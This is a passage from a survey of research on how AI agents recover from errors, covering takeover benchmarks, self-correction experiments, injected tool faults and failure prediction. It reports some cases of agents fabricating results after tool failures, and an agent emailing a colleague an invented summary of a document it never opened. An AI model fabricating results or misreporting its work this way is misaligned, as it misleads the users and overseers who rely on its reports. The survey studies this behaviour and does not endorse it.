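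The order of the models also changed. Claude 4 Sonnet solved the most tasks from a fresh start (34.8%) but ranked third in recovery, while GPT-5 ranked first in recovery despite solving only 20.2% from a fresh start. Letta concludes that recovery is a separate ability from solving tasks, and the conference abstract for *Recovery-Bench* also treats it as a distinct measure. The change in ranking is some evidence for this, but it covers only five models, and Letta gives no margins of error.

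The average score may also have fallen because the recovery tasks are ones that gpt-4o-mini failed, which leaves out the easiest tasks. If gpt-4o-mini had solved 17% of all the tasks, and the stronger models could solve all of those too, their average on the remaining tasks would be (26.3 − 17)/(100 − 17), or 11.2%, even from a fresh start. The bad state would then not have lowered their scores. Letta doesn't report how many tasks gpt-4o-mini solved, but it was probably well under 17%, since GPT-5 solved only 20.2%. Leaving out the easiest tasks is therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall.

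Letta also varied what the new agent received, which is more informative because the tasks stayed the same. Agents did best when they got only the files and other changes that gpt-4o-mini had left. They did worse when they also got a summary of its actions, and worst when they got the full history. Letta calls this *context pollution*, meaning that old mistakes in the context mislead the agent.

Low scores on a takeover test can also come from the harness. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reused 12 Recovery-Bench states with three GPT-5.6 models to compare retrying, verifying the current result, and replacing the agent as responses to a failure. In 487 of 864 runs, the model didn't follow the experiment's protocol, so the benchmark never checked its work. The actions that looked best in one set of trials succeeded only 1.4% to 8.3% of the time in another,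 but these rates are weak evidence of how well the models repair mistakes.

Xu, Yang and colleagues also prove that reporting only which action wins isn't enough. If one action succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, then in a single comparison the first wins 18% of the time, the second wins 8%, and they tie 74%. Actions that succeed 20% and 10% of the time give the same three figures. With the GPT-5.6 Luna model, repeated trials agreed on the best action 85.4% of the time, and in every case of agreement all the actions had failed.

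### What happened in CUA-Recovery

In the main experiment, Hu and colleagues gave each agent states from its own failures. The table shows the lowest and highest result for each agent across the six depths. The last column shows each agent's results on the shorter original tasks from a clean start.

| | States | Noticed a problem | Completed in any of three tries | Clean start, any of three tries |
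|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 69 | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 18.8–44.0% | 0.0–7.7% | 68.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% | 66.9% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 21.8–32.7% | 2.3–6.4% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 571 | 14.3–25.8% | 0.0–1.2% | 9.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 14.1–26.1% | 0.0–0.9% | 5.1% |

Agents that noticed more problems did not generally complete more tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of noticing at any depth but completed few tasks, while Kimi-K3 noticed the fewest problems and completed the second most tasks. GPT 5.5 met between 54.9% and 68.5% of the weighted requirements, depending on the depth, so it did much of the remaining work even when it didn't finish.

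The gap between the last two columns overstates how much inheriting an error hurts performance, because the takeover tasks typically combine three of the shorter ones and each agent had already failed every task it took over. The judge was also slightly strict. On 80 tasks attempted by two of the open models, people accepted 25.0% and the judge accepted 18.8%, and the judge never accepted a task that people had rejected.

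The results for the strongest agents are based on very few states. GPT 5.5 contributed only 69 across all six depths. Its best result, 25.5%, was at depth 20. A failure that qualifies at depth 20 also qualifies at every smaller depth, so at most 13 of the 69 states can be at depth 20. No whole number of successes out of 13 or fewer gives 25.5%, so that figure can't be a simple share of the states. It is safest to read it as a success rate of about one in four on roughly a dozen states.

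### Noticing an error and fixing it

Hu and colleagues also sorted individual runs by whether the agent had noticed a problem. On average across the six agents, 15.6% of the aware runs passed and 12.2% of the unaware runs did. Aware runs did better for every agent, but the difference ranged from only 0.4 to 6.3 percentage points. (These pass rates come from a program that checks the final result, so they aren't comparable with the completion rates in the table.)

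Agents often named a problem but left the damage in place or repaired only part of it. The 12.2% pass rate among unaware runs is harder to explain, since Hu and colleagues report that agents in these runs almost never went back over the earlier work. The judge looked for awareness only in the first three pieces of reasoning after the takeover, so an agent that found the error ten steps later would count as unaware. In other runs, the final check may not have depended on the error.

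An error may also become easier for an agent to notice as its consequences build up, even though it becomes harder to fix. Just after the trophy agent miscounts, nothing looks wrong, but it would only need to count again to fix the error. Once it has placed the order, a confirmation for nine trophies gives it another chance to notice the mismatch, but the shop may not accept changes.

Limited context also makes recovery harder. The agents could see only the latest 20 screenshots, so at depth 25 the root cause was no longer visible. Between depths 20 and 25, GPT 5.5's awareness rose from 16.2% to 21.0%, but its completion rate fell from 25.5% to 18.9%. Claude Opus 4.8's awareness rose from 18.8% to 27.3%, and its completion rate fell from 7.7% to zero. Hu and colleagues suggest that the agents could see the symptoms better but no longer had evidence of the cause.

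This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Claude's fall from 7.7% to zero amounts to one or two states. Awareness fell over the same interval for Kimi-K3 and EvoCUA-32B, and GPT 5.5's awareness had peaked at depth 10. The depths also contain different sets of failures. Depth 0 has 602 states and depth 25 has 231, because the later states could come only from runs that continued long enough with the error still hidden. Comparing the depths within those 231 failures alone would show the effect of an error's age more clearly.

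### Going back without being asked

*Lost in Recovery* tests whether the agent can return to the point where it went wrong, both when asked to and when not, whereas the tests so far measure whether it can finish the task.

For this study, Bang and colleagues replayed successful runs three times each and kept only those that succeeded every time. At a chosen point in each run, they had a copy of the same model go off course on purpose, with instructions to make the screen look completely different. In the main version, the copy took one action, or two when the model was GPT-5.4.

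In the unprompted condition, the agent continued with its usual instructions. In the requested condition, it received a screenshot of the earlier state and instructions to return to it. The agent passed if the screen matched the earlier one and replaying the rest of the original run from there still completed the task. The table shows how often agents passed in the unprompted condition under different step limits.

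| | 2 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

The three general-purpose models at the top did worse when they had more steps. Bang and colleagues take this as a sign that extra steps don't solve the problem. A likelier reason is that the test checks whether the agent is back in its pre-error state when it stops. An agent that undoes the error in two steps and spends the next eight working on the task fails because it has moved on from that state. An agent would also fail if it found a valid route that didn't pass through that state. Both count as spontaneous recovery, so the unprompted rates in the table probably underestimate it.

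Requests raised the pass rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points. Bang and colleagues conclude that agents have a latent ability to recover that they don't use during normal work. But besides having a reason to try, the agents also learned from the request that they were in the wrong place, where to go and why they should stop there. The comparison shows that agents can often return once someone else has diagnosed the problem, but not that they could have diagnosed it themselves.

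### Breaking the tools on purpose

Researchers can also create a bad state by making a tool fail while keeping the task solvable. They can then compare the results with runs in which nothing broke.

In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave agents 830 database questions and a library of 4,450 functions. Every question had at least two separate solutions. When an agent called a function it needed, it could get a message saying the function was unavailable and to try another. Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 41.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60.5% to 38.4% for GPT-4o. The three open models lost similar proportions, and larger models weren't noticeably more resilient.

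These models are all old now, so the reasons for failure are more useful than the scores. In more than half of the failed runs, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When the researchers gave Qwen 2.5 only the three relevant functions, the fault made little difference. The agents' main difficulty was finding an alternative in a large library, even though the error message had told them to look for one. Qwen 2.5 also tended to keep trying when Wang, Hager and colleagues disabled every solution, while Llama 3.3 gave up more readily.

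A function that reports its own failure is a fairly easy test of recovery. Kraishan tested six models on 24 tasks, comparing three faults of this kind with one in which the tool returned a plausible but wrong value. The table gives the results for each fault and for trials without a fault.

| | Treated as a problem | Ended in the same state as a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
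| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

The top row, where the call had worked, is the baseline for the others. Agents reported a problem in 26.8% of those trials, so some of the 58.8% for wrong values may be reactions to something other than the fault. Two runs of the same model on the same task, with no fault in either, ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. About 40% of runs with a timeout ended in a different state, which is close to the rate without any fault. Only the missing tool clearly did harm, and it is the one fault that a retry can't fix.

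The 60.4% recovery rate for wrong values may include agents that passed the wrong number on to the user. Kraishan measured recovery by the state of the environment, and the fault changed only what the agent read.

Kraishan's results also match CUA-Recovery's finding that noticing a problem does little to help agents recover. Agents recovered in 55.6% of trials where they had noticed a problem and 55.7% where they hadn't. Among trials with the same kind of fault, agents that noticed were somewhat more likely to recover, but the link became weak and uncertain once Kraishan also accounted for the model. Telling two Claude models to check every result didn't make them notice more wrong values.

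An attempt to recover can also leave things worse. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports tests of nine kinds of fault in tools that worked with real files, a database and a local web server. How agents failed depended more on the type of fault than on the choice of model. The paper warns that agents may keep retrying after a permanent fault, drift from the goal, or invent a result. An invented result is especially awkward for a recovery study because the agent seems to be making progress again.

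### Which bad states make a fair test?

Using only failed runs biases a takeover test, much as it biases a recovery share counted from logs. The agent gets a new attempt at each error, but selecting failed runs has already removed most of the easy errors. Suppose half of an agent's errors are easy, with a 90% chance of recovery, and half are hard, with a 10% chance, and that a run fails whenever the agent doesn't recover.

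| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ordinary runs | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| The 100 runs that failed | 10 | 90 | 18% |

If the same agent takes over its 100 failed runs just after each error, it recovers in 9 of the 10 easy cases and 9 of the 90 hard ones. It scores 18% on this takeover test, although it recovers from half of its errors in ordinary work. Selecting only failed runs could explain much of the gap between Duan and colleagues' figures and those in CUA-Recovery. The rest could come from the scoring, since Duan and colleagues asked only whether the agent fixed the error, while Hu and colleagues required it to finish the task.

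The lower figure is still useful to an operator who finds that an agent has been off course for 20 steps. The agent has had time to fix that error and hasn't. CUA-Recovery is closer to this situation than an average over all errors, many of which agents fix within two steps.

Some tasks may also have become impossible. In another of Hu and colleagues' cases, GPT 5.5 emailed a colleague a summary of a document it had never opened, with invented details and a deadline. No later action can unsend the email. The rules for choosing states require that the task was solvable before the root cause, but not that it is still solvable at the takeover. If a fifth of the states were unrecoverable, a perfect agent would score 80%.

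*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a way to measure this ceiling by replaying a failed run up to a chosen point, applying a known correct solution and checking whether the task now passes. The share of runs that were still recoverable differed between benchmarks, and even between two parts of the customer service benchmark τ²-Bench. Without such a check, a low takeover score could reflect unrecoverable states as much as the agents' inability to recover.

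Injected faults avoid the filter, because the researcher decides where they occur. But they may not resemble the errors that agents make. Hu and colleagues traced 57.3% of the root causes in their test to planning or perception, such as using records from the wrong year, and only 19.1% to execution, such as clicking the wrong button. In a sample from GUI-Reflection, a training set with injected errors, they classed 71.2% of the errors as execution errors. A tool timeout leaves the agent's beliefs about its work correct, whereas the trophy agent has to discover that one of its own beliefs is false.

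An injected error can come closer to this. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports an experiment that inserts a wrong but valid argument into a tool call and compares the run with a clean run of the same task. The wrong argument resembles a mistake that an agent might make, and the clean run shows what would have happened without it.

It also matters whose history the agent inherits. Letta's five models read a weaker model's commands, which they might have been quick to distrust or might have copied. Hu and colleagues largely avoided this problem by giving agents their own failures, although they also had a small model specially trained on recoveries take over from other models. Even an agent's own history may differ from the original, because experts had edited out earlier mistakes, and Hu and colleagues define the history as screenshots and actions and don't mention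 the agent's reasoning.

An agent that sees only that it entered "nine" may be more likely to question the number than one that remembers counting the categories, but it may also be less able to work out where the number came from. None of these studies gave an agent the same state with and without its original reasoning, so we don't know whether the missing reasoning makes recovery look easier or harder in takeover tests.

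## Can models correct themselves without outside feedback?

In CUA-Recovery, agents that noticed a problem were barely more likely to finish the task than agents that didn't. Experiments on single answers help explain why, because they can test each part of a correction separately. In these experiments, models could often fix a mistake when prompted to look for it, but otherwise left it alone. Asking a model to check everything is risky, because the model can change right answers to wrong ones.

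### What a correction requires

To correct itself, a model has to detect that something is wrong, find the mistake, produce a better answer and keep it in place of the old one. The agent that ordered nine trophies for ten award categories would have had to detect a problem with the order, trace the problem to its miscount, recount correctly and change the order.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats the first three as separate abilities. It reports that GPT-3.5 detected 82% of errors and a Claude model only 10%. A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a model that called every answer wrong would detect 100% of errors. GPT-3.5's higher detection rate therefore doesn't show that it is the better critic.

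Finding the mistake may not be enough either. In an experiment from *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini fixed 16.9% of wrong answers when told only that they were wrong. Hints about which words were suspect raised this to 19.9%. About 80% of the answers stayed wrong even with the hints, so the main obstacle for this fairly old model was producing a better answer.

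Keeping the better answer is harder than it sounds, because a model that revises its work will also revise some work that was right. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the effect on accuracy as

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*f* − *ah*

Here *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *f* is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and *h* is the share of right answers that revision breaks. Two of Zhang's results show how much depends on *a*.

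| | Right at first (*a*) | Wrong answers fixed (*f*) | Right answers broken (*h*) | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths problems | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no reading questions | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

Both models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The larger model changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it still lost accuracy because many more of its first answers were right. With its values of *f* and *h*, revision helps only if fewer than about 87% of first answers are right. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

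### Early optimism and its reversal

Two papers from 2023 reported large gains from self-correction. In Self-Refine, a model criticises its own answer and rewrites it, and in Reflexion, an agent writes down lessons from a failed attempt before trying again.

Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested *intrinsic self-correction*, in which a model reviews its answer and then answers again without any new information about whether it was right. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1%.

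Huang and colleagues traced the earlier gains to outside help that the model would not normally have. The Reflexion experiments used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so revision could never turn a right answer into a wrong one. In the formula above, this sets *h* to zero. With the same help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7%.

Self-Refine had a different problem. On a writing task with fixed requirements, its feedback instructions described the task better than its original instructions. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller description in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and revising it lowered the score to 75.1.

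A weak first prompt may also have inflated Zhang's largest gain on the maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B got only 17.4% of them right at first, but it solved 63.9% of a sample from the same collection in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025).

Asking a model to review its answer can mislead it, because people rarely ask for a review when they think an answer is right. Zhang compared five wordings of the request on 11 models, using the yes/no questions. All five lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording lowered it least, and stronger encouragement to change the answer made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

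### What newer models can do

By 2026, the results were more favourable. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found that revision improved accuracy on average in every benchmark they used. The table gives some of their results, with the last two columns calculated from their counts.

| | First answer right | Revised answer right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
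|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic formulas | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, logic formulas | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, open-ended reasoning | 80.9% | 82.3% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert multiple choice | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, expert multiple choice | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |

In the logic problems, the model has to choose "true" or "false" for each variable so that a whole formula is true. Finding such a combination can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values, and revision worked very well on these problems. On the expert questions, a model can't check an answer without knowing the subject, and revision made nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned about three-quarters of its right answers, many of which had probably been lucky guesses.

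Some of the improvement may come from the extra computation that revising an answer takes. Stav and colleagues compared a single answer with a revised one, but did not test other ways of using the same amount of computation. That comparison matters because Huang and colleagues found that several copies of a model debating a problem scored 83.0%, while a majority vote among the same number of independent answers scored 88.2%.

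*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* proposes a less hopeful explanation for why strong models gain little from self-correction. Its *error depth hypothesis* is that stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are deeper and harder for them to correct. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, points out that if this is right, self-correction could get worse as models improve.

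The evidence for this hypothesis is mixed. Gemini 3 Pro fixed a smaller share of its mistakes on open-ended reasoning than any of the four weaker models in the study, which fits the hypothesis. But it fixed all of its mistakes on the logic formulas, and on multiple-choice reasoning it fixed 25%, a larger share than three of the four weaker models did. Zhang's formula also explains why strong models gain little without assuming that their errors are deeper.

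### The self-correction blind spot

In revision experiments, the model is told to look again. An agent in the middle of a task usually gets no such instruction, so it also matters whether a model will question its own work unprompted. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested this by putting the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In the simplest kind of item, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the wrong answer is 3.

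A model that corrects the user has shown that it knows enough to fix the mistake. Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

1 − (accuracy when the mistake is in the model's reply) ÷ (accuracy when it is in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when an error is in the user's message, but only half as often (40%) when the error is in its own output, its blind spot is 50%. The average blind spot across 14 openly available models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%.

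Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B answered correctly 11.7% of the time without "Wait" and 86.8% with it, slightly above the 84.3% it reached with reasoning on. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples, which seldom show anyone making a mistake and correcting it. Training on such corrections also reduced the blind spot.

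"Wait" is a form of outside help, though, because the experimenter adds it knowing that the answer is wrong. Every item in the test contained a mistake, so the results can't show how often the same word would lead a model to change a right answer to a wrong one. An operator who inserted "Wait" after every step of an agent's work would need to know that.

The measured size of the blind spot also depends on the use of planted mistakes. When Tsui showed models their own natural mistakes as if they came from someone else, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Tsui treats this as the minimum share that the models had the knowledge to fix. The models may have lacked the knowledge to fix many of the rest, in which case a reminder to look again would not have helped.

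### Reasoning models and bad thoughts

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, had a small or negative blind spot in Tsui's tests. A model can have a small blind spot and still recover poorly. On a set of difficult maths problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached the right answer 49.1% of the time when the mistake was the user's and 48.9% when it was its own, so its blind spot was close to zero even though it failed about half the time in both cases.

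Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted unhelpful passages into models' reasoning. Some passages were empty rambling, some solved an unrelated question (such as one about photosynthesis when the problem was about polynomials), some answered a slightly altered version of the question, and some contained an error that led to a wrong answer. The models could then continue thinking for as long as they needed.

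When Yang and colleagues asked whether a passage was helpful, the models usually recognised that rambling, irrelevant and misdirected passages were not. They were much worse at spotting incorrect reasoning about the right question, and worse at judging such reasoning than at solving the problem from scratch. But even the types of passage they easily recognised as unhelpful lowered their accuracy when placed in their own reasoning. Often a model continued with the irrelevant topic.

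In three model families, larger models were more easily distracted than smaller ones by short irrelevant passages. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped a lot with incorrect reasoning and with long misdirected passages, but accuracy stayed well below its level with no bad reasoning in the context. These were all fairly small models from early 2025, so current ones may do better. The experiment still shows that a model that can recognise bad reasoning won't necessarily do so while it works.

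### Do errors breed more errors?

An uncorrected mistake stays in the model's context, where it can affect later work. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether such mistakes make new ones more likely. They chose a task so simple that failures could not come from bad planning or missing knowledge.

The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. Each turn names one or more words, and the model must add their numbers to a running total. Adding "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31) gives a total of 57, and then adding "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) brings it to −39. The list of words serves as the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, so the model only has to look up numbers and add them.

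In the main experiment, the models were given one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest of the seven models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would take 69 turns to fall that low. The models could reliably look up numbers or add pairs of numbers over long runs when they did only one of these tasks, so the difficulty was in keeping the running total.

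Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Length alone could explain this, since *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites evidence that extra text can lower accuracy even when it is only blank space. The model's own earlier mistakes could also be responsible. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

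Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the history was entirely correct, so length mattered. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect *self-conditioning*, where a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own earlier mistakes.

Larger models handled long histories better. Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which are far bigger than the models in the main experiment, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history was correct. However, a history of mistakes lowered their accuracy too.

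Explicit reasoning protected the Qwen3 models from self-conditioning. With reasoning switched on, they were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while DeepSeek-V3 could not manage more than six without writing out its working. Asking the Gemma3 models to "think step by step" did not remove self-conditioning, so the training behind reasoning models may matter. The software also deleted each turn's reasoning before the next turn, which may have helped by leaving less text containing mistakes for the models to imitate.

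Telling models to recheck the total every turn gave mixed results. The Gemma3 models did better at first, but their checks filled the context window and their accuracy collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

### Why this is evidence of cause and effect

In ordinary logs, errors can cluster without causing one another, because a hard task or a weak model will produce many errors both early and late. Sinha and colleagues chose how many mistakes the history contained, so task difficulty and model ability cannot explain why accuracy fell as that number rose. They also kept the length and format of the history the same, so the mistakes themselves are the likely cause.

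The scoring rule strengthens this conclusion. It counts a turn as correct if the model changes the previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong. If the history gives 60 instead of 57 before "doubt" and "cable", the correct next answer is −36. An old mistake doesn't automatically make later answers wrong, so the additional errors are new ones.

If applied strictly, the same rule would mark a model wrong for returning to the true total of −39, so a successful self-correction could be counted as another mistake. This is unlikely to explain the results for models without reasoning, because restoring the true total at turn 100 would require adding about a hundred numbers at once, and even the largest of these models could not add more than six. The results for reasoning models are harder to reconcile with the rule. These models did not refer to their earlier totals and may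 have added up all the words again each time, in which case it is unclear why the rule did not mark them wrong.

In the three-state model from earlier, self-conditioning means that *q*, the chance of a new error, rises with the number of errors already in the context. The experiment measured whether models made new mistakes, not whether they repaired old ones, so it provides no direct evidence about *r*, the chance of recovery.

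Sinha and colleagues also looked for the pattern in failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimated that self-conditioning resembled about 20% of failures on the general assistant benchmark GAIA, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop, and 48% on the household benchmark ALFWorld. These are judgments about why runs failed, so they are much weaker evidence of cause than the experiment.

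### Wrong assumptions that persist

Laban and Hayashi studied mistakes that begin with a guess. They had a simulated user reveal complete instructions one piece at a time. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. The answer is five hours. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours and then have to abandon that answer once the user does.

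The study tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions arrived in pieces over several messages. When the same pieces arrived as a list in one message, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so splitting the instructions had removed little information.

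Most of the drop came from inconsistency. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times, and a model's best results fell by only 16%, while the gap between its best and worst results more than doubled. Reasoning did not help, as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 kept 64.1% and 60.8% of their single-message performance, about as much as the other models typically did. In the adding task, by contrast, a model had all the information it needed at every turn, so it had no reason to guess.

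Early guesses seem to be part of the problem. On programming and maths tasks, models averaged 30.9 out of 100 when they first proposed a solution in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when they did so only in the last fifth. Models may have answered early on different problems, so this comparison alone doesn't show that guessing early lowered the scores. But the solutions also showed signs of old assumptions, as even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from complete instructions.

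Another test comes closer to isolating the effect of the earlier conversation. After giving the last piece, the user repeated all of them in one message. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when given the same list with no earlier conversation. The score was about 14 points lower after the conversation, even though the final message contained everything needed for the task.

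Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the basic comparison with five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five still did worse when instructions arrived gradually. Li and colleagues then took finished conversations, replaced all of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a clear right answer, this fixed 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) and harmed 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%). Replacements as long as the original replies had nearly the same average effect as short ones, so the benefit did not come simply from a shorter context.

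Some of these answers might have changed anyway, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Li and colleagues edited single replies and repeated 60 of the most influential edits. Only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times. Removing earlier replies helped when the model had to call functions but hurt when it had to write code, presumably because some of the earlier code was useful.

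Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the underlying problem is a gap between what the user means and what the model infers, not a lack of ability. This may well explain the first wrong guess, but it explains less fully why GPT-4o scored lower after the user had restated everything.

### From single answers to agents

Agents have an advantage over the models in most of these experiments because their actions produce results that can reveal a mistake. As with the logic formulas, a software test lets an agent check an answer that was hard to find. Agents may also question tool results more readily than their own replies. Tsui's experiments suggest that models do this with text from outside their replies, but Tsui did not test tool results.

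Feedback helps only if it distinguishes the wrong belief from the right one. Wang and colleagues warn that without such feedback, repeated revision can reinforce a wrong diagnosis. The agent that kept removing products from its shop received ambiguous feedback, because its falling sales were consistent with both the wrong belief and the right one.

Often the environment gives no sign of trouble. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long data analyses, where a wrong table from an early step can produce believable numbers for the rest of the project. Errors specific to long work made up 52% of failures for GPT-5.4 and 69% for Kimi-K2.6. The largest group was "cascade errors", in which the current step is correct but relies on a wrong result from an earlier one. An agent in this situation has little more information than a model rereading its own answer, so the single-answer results probably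 apply best here.

Those results are probably too pessimistic for environments that do expose mistakes. In Snorkel AI's study, coding agents fixed most of their failed commands without anyone telling them to look again.

Agents may also recover more often if they can test an action before taking it. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) studied agents in fully predictable environments. Agents that chose one step at a time rarely recovered from an early mistake, while agents that compared the longer-term results of several options recovered consistently, wherever the first mistake occurred. Such comparisons are much harder when an agent can't predict what its actions will do.

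Agents also have more to repair than their answers. A model can replace a wrong answer by writing a new one, but *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) points out that changing a decision in the context does not undo the changes the agent has already made to its environment.

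## What predicts recovery rather than further breakdown?

Researchers have studied several signs that might help an operator judge whether a derailed agent will recover, but most of the evidence is *correlational*. It comes from comparing different errors on different tasks, and a hard task can produce both the warning sign and the failure. *Within-task* evidence avoids this problem because it comes from comparing several runs of one task by one model. *Experimental* evidence is better still, because the researchers change the suspected cause themselves.

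### Task difficulty

Some programs monitor an agent's run and predict whether it will fail. Their developers usually report AUROC, the chance that the program rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5, and published scores are often between 0.85 and 0.94.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how a predictor can score this well without using any information from the run. In its example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. The predictor gives every attempt the failure rate of its task. The ten failed and ten successful runs form 100 pairs, of which the predictor ranks 81 correctly and one wrongly, with 18 ties, for an AUROC of 0.90. But it gives all ten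 attempts at a task the same score, so an operator can't use it to identify which of them is going wrong.

Predictors also scored higher overall than within tasks on 80,036 real coding runs. A predictor that used only the failure rate for each combination of model and task scored 0.945 overall and exactly 0.5 within tasks. Another that used the first five turns of each run scored 0.69 overall and 0.54 within tasks. The overall score is weak evidence of how well a predictor judges individual runs, because more than 99.9% of the pairs used to compute it compare different tasks or different models.

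Task difficulty is therefore a strong predictor of task failure. It may not predict recovery from a particular error, but any study of recovery that mixes tasks could inadvertently be measuring difficulty.

### How visible the error is

The best experimental evidence is about how visible the error is. In Kraishan's experiment, agents noticed error messages far more often than plausible wrong values, but they seemed to recover from both about equally often. However, the measure of recovery could miss wrong numbers that agents passed on to the user.

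*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured the response to each fault more directly. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks that use simulated tools. Agents attempted every task with working tools and again under each of four faults. A faulty tool returned either an error message or a wrong result in the right format, and the fault either disappeared after one call or was permanent. The table shows the nine models' average recovery rate under each fault. The bottom row is calculated from the published differences.

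| | Fault disappears after one call | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Wrong result, no message | 27.7% | 17.6% |

An agent recovered if it retried successfully, found another route, or stopped when no route was left. Visibility and whether a simple retry would work both made a large difference to recovery. The same tasks appear in every cell, so differences in task difficulty can't explain the gaps between cells.

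These figures come from runs in which the prompt warned that tools might fail and described how to respond. The warning had a large effect on some models. When a tool returned a single wrong result, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 6.75% of tasks without the warning and 43.25% with it. Kraishan's one-line instruction to check every result had no such effect, perhaps because it didn't describe what to do next. A recovery that follows the warning is still spontaneous, because an operator can include the warning before every run.

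Zhu and colleagues also varied task structure. Agents recovered most often when a failed tool had a direct substitute, and less often as tasks gained steps and branches. This is experimental evidence that complexity makes recovery harder, although the more complex tasks were also longer.

### Time and failed attempts

Most recoveries in ReInBench came within a few steps, so an agent is less likely to recover from an error that has lasted twenty steps than from a new one. This may be because the errors that are easy to correct have already been corrected by then.

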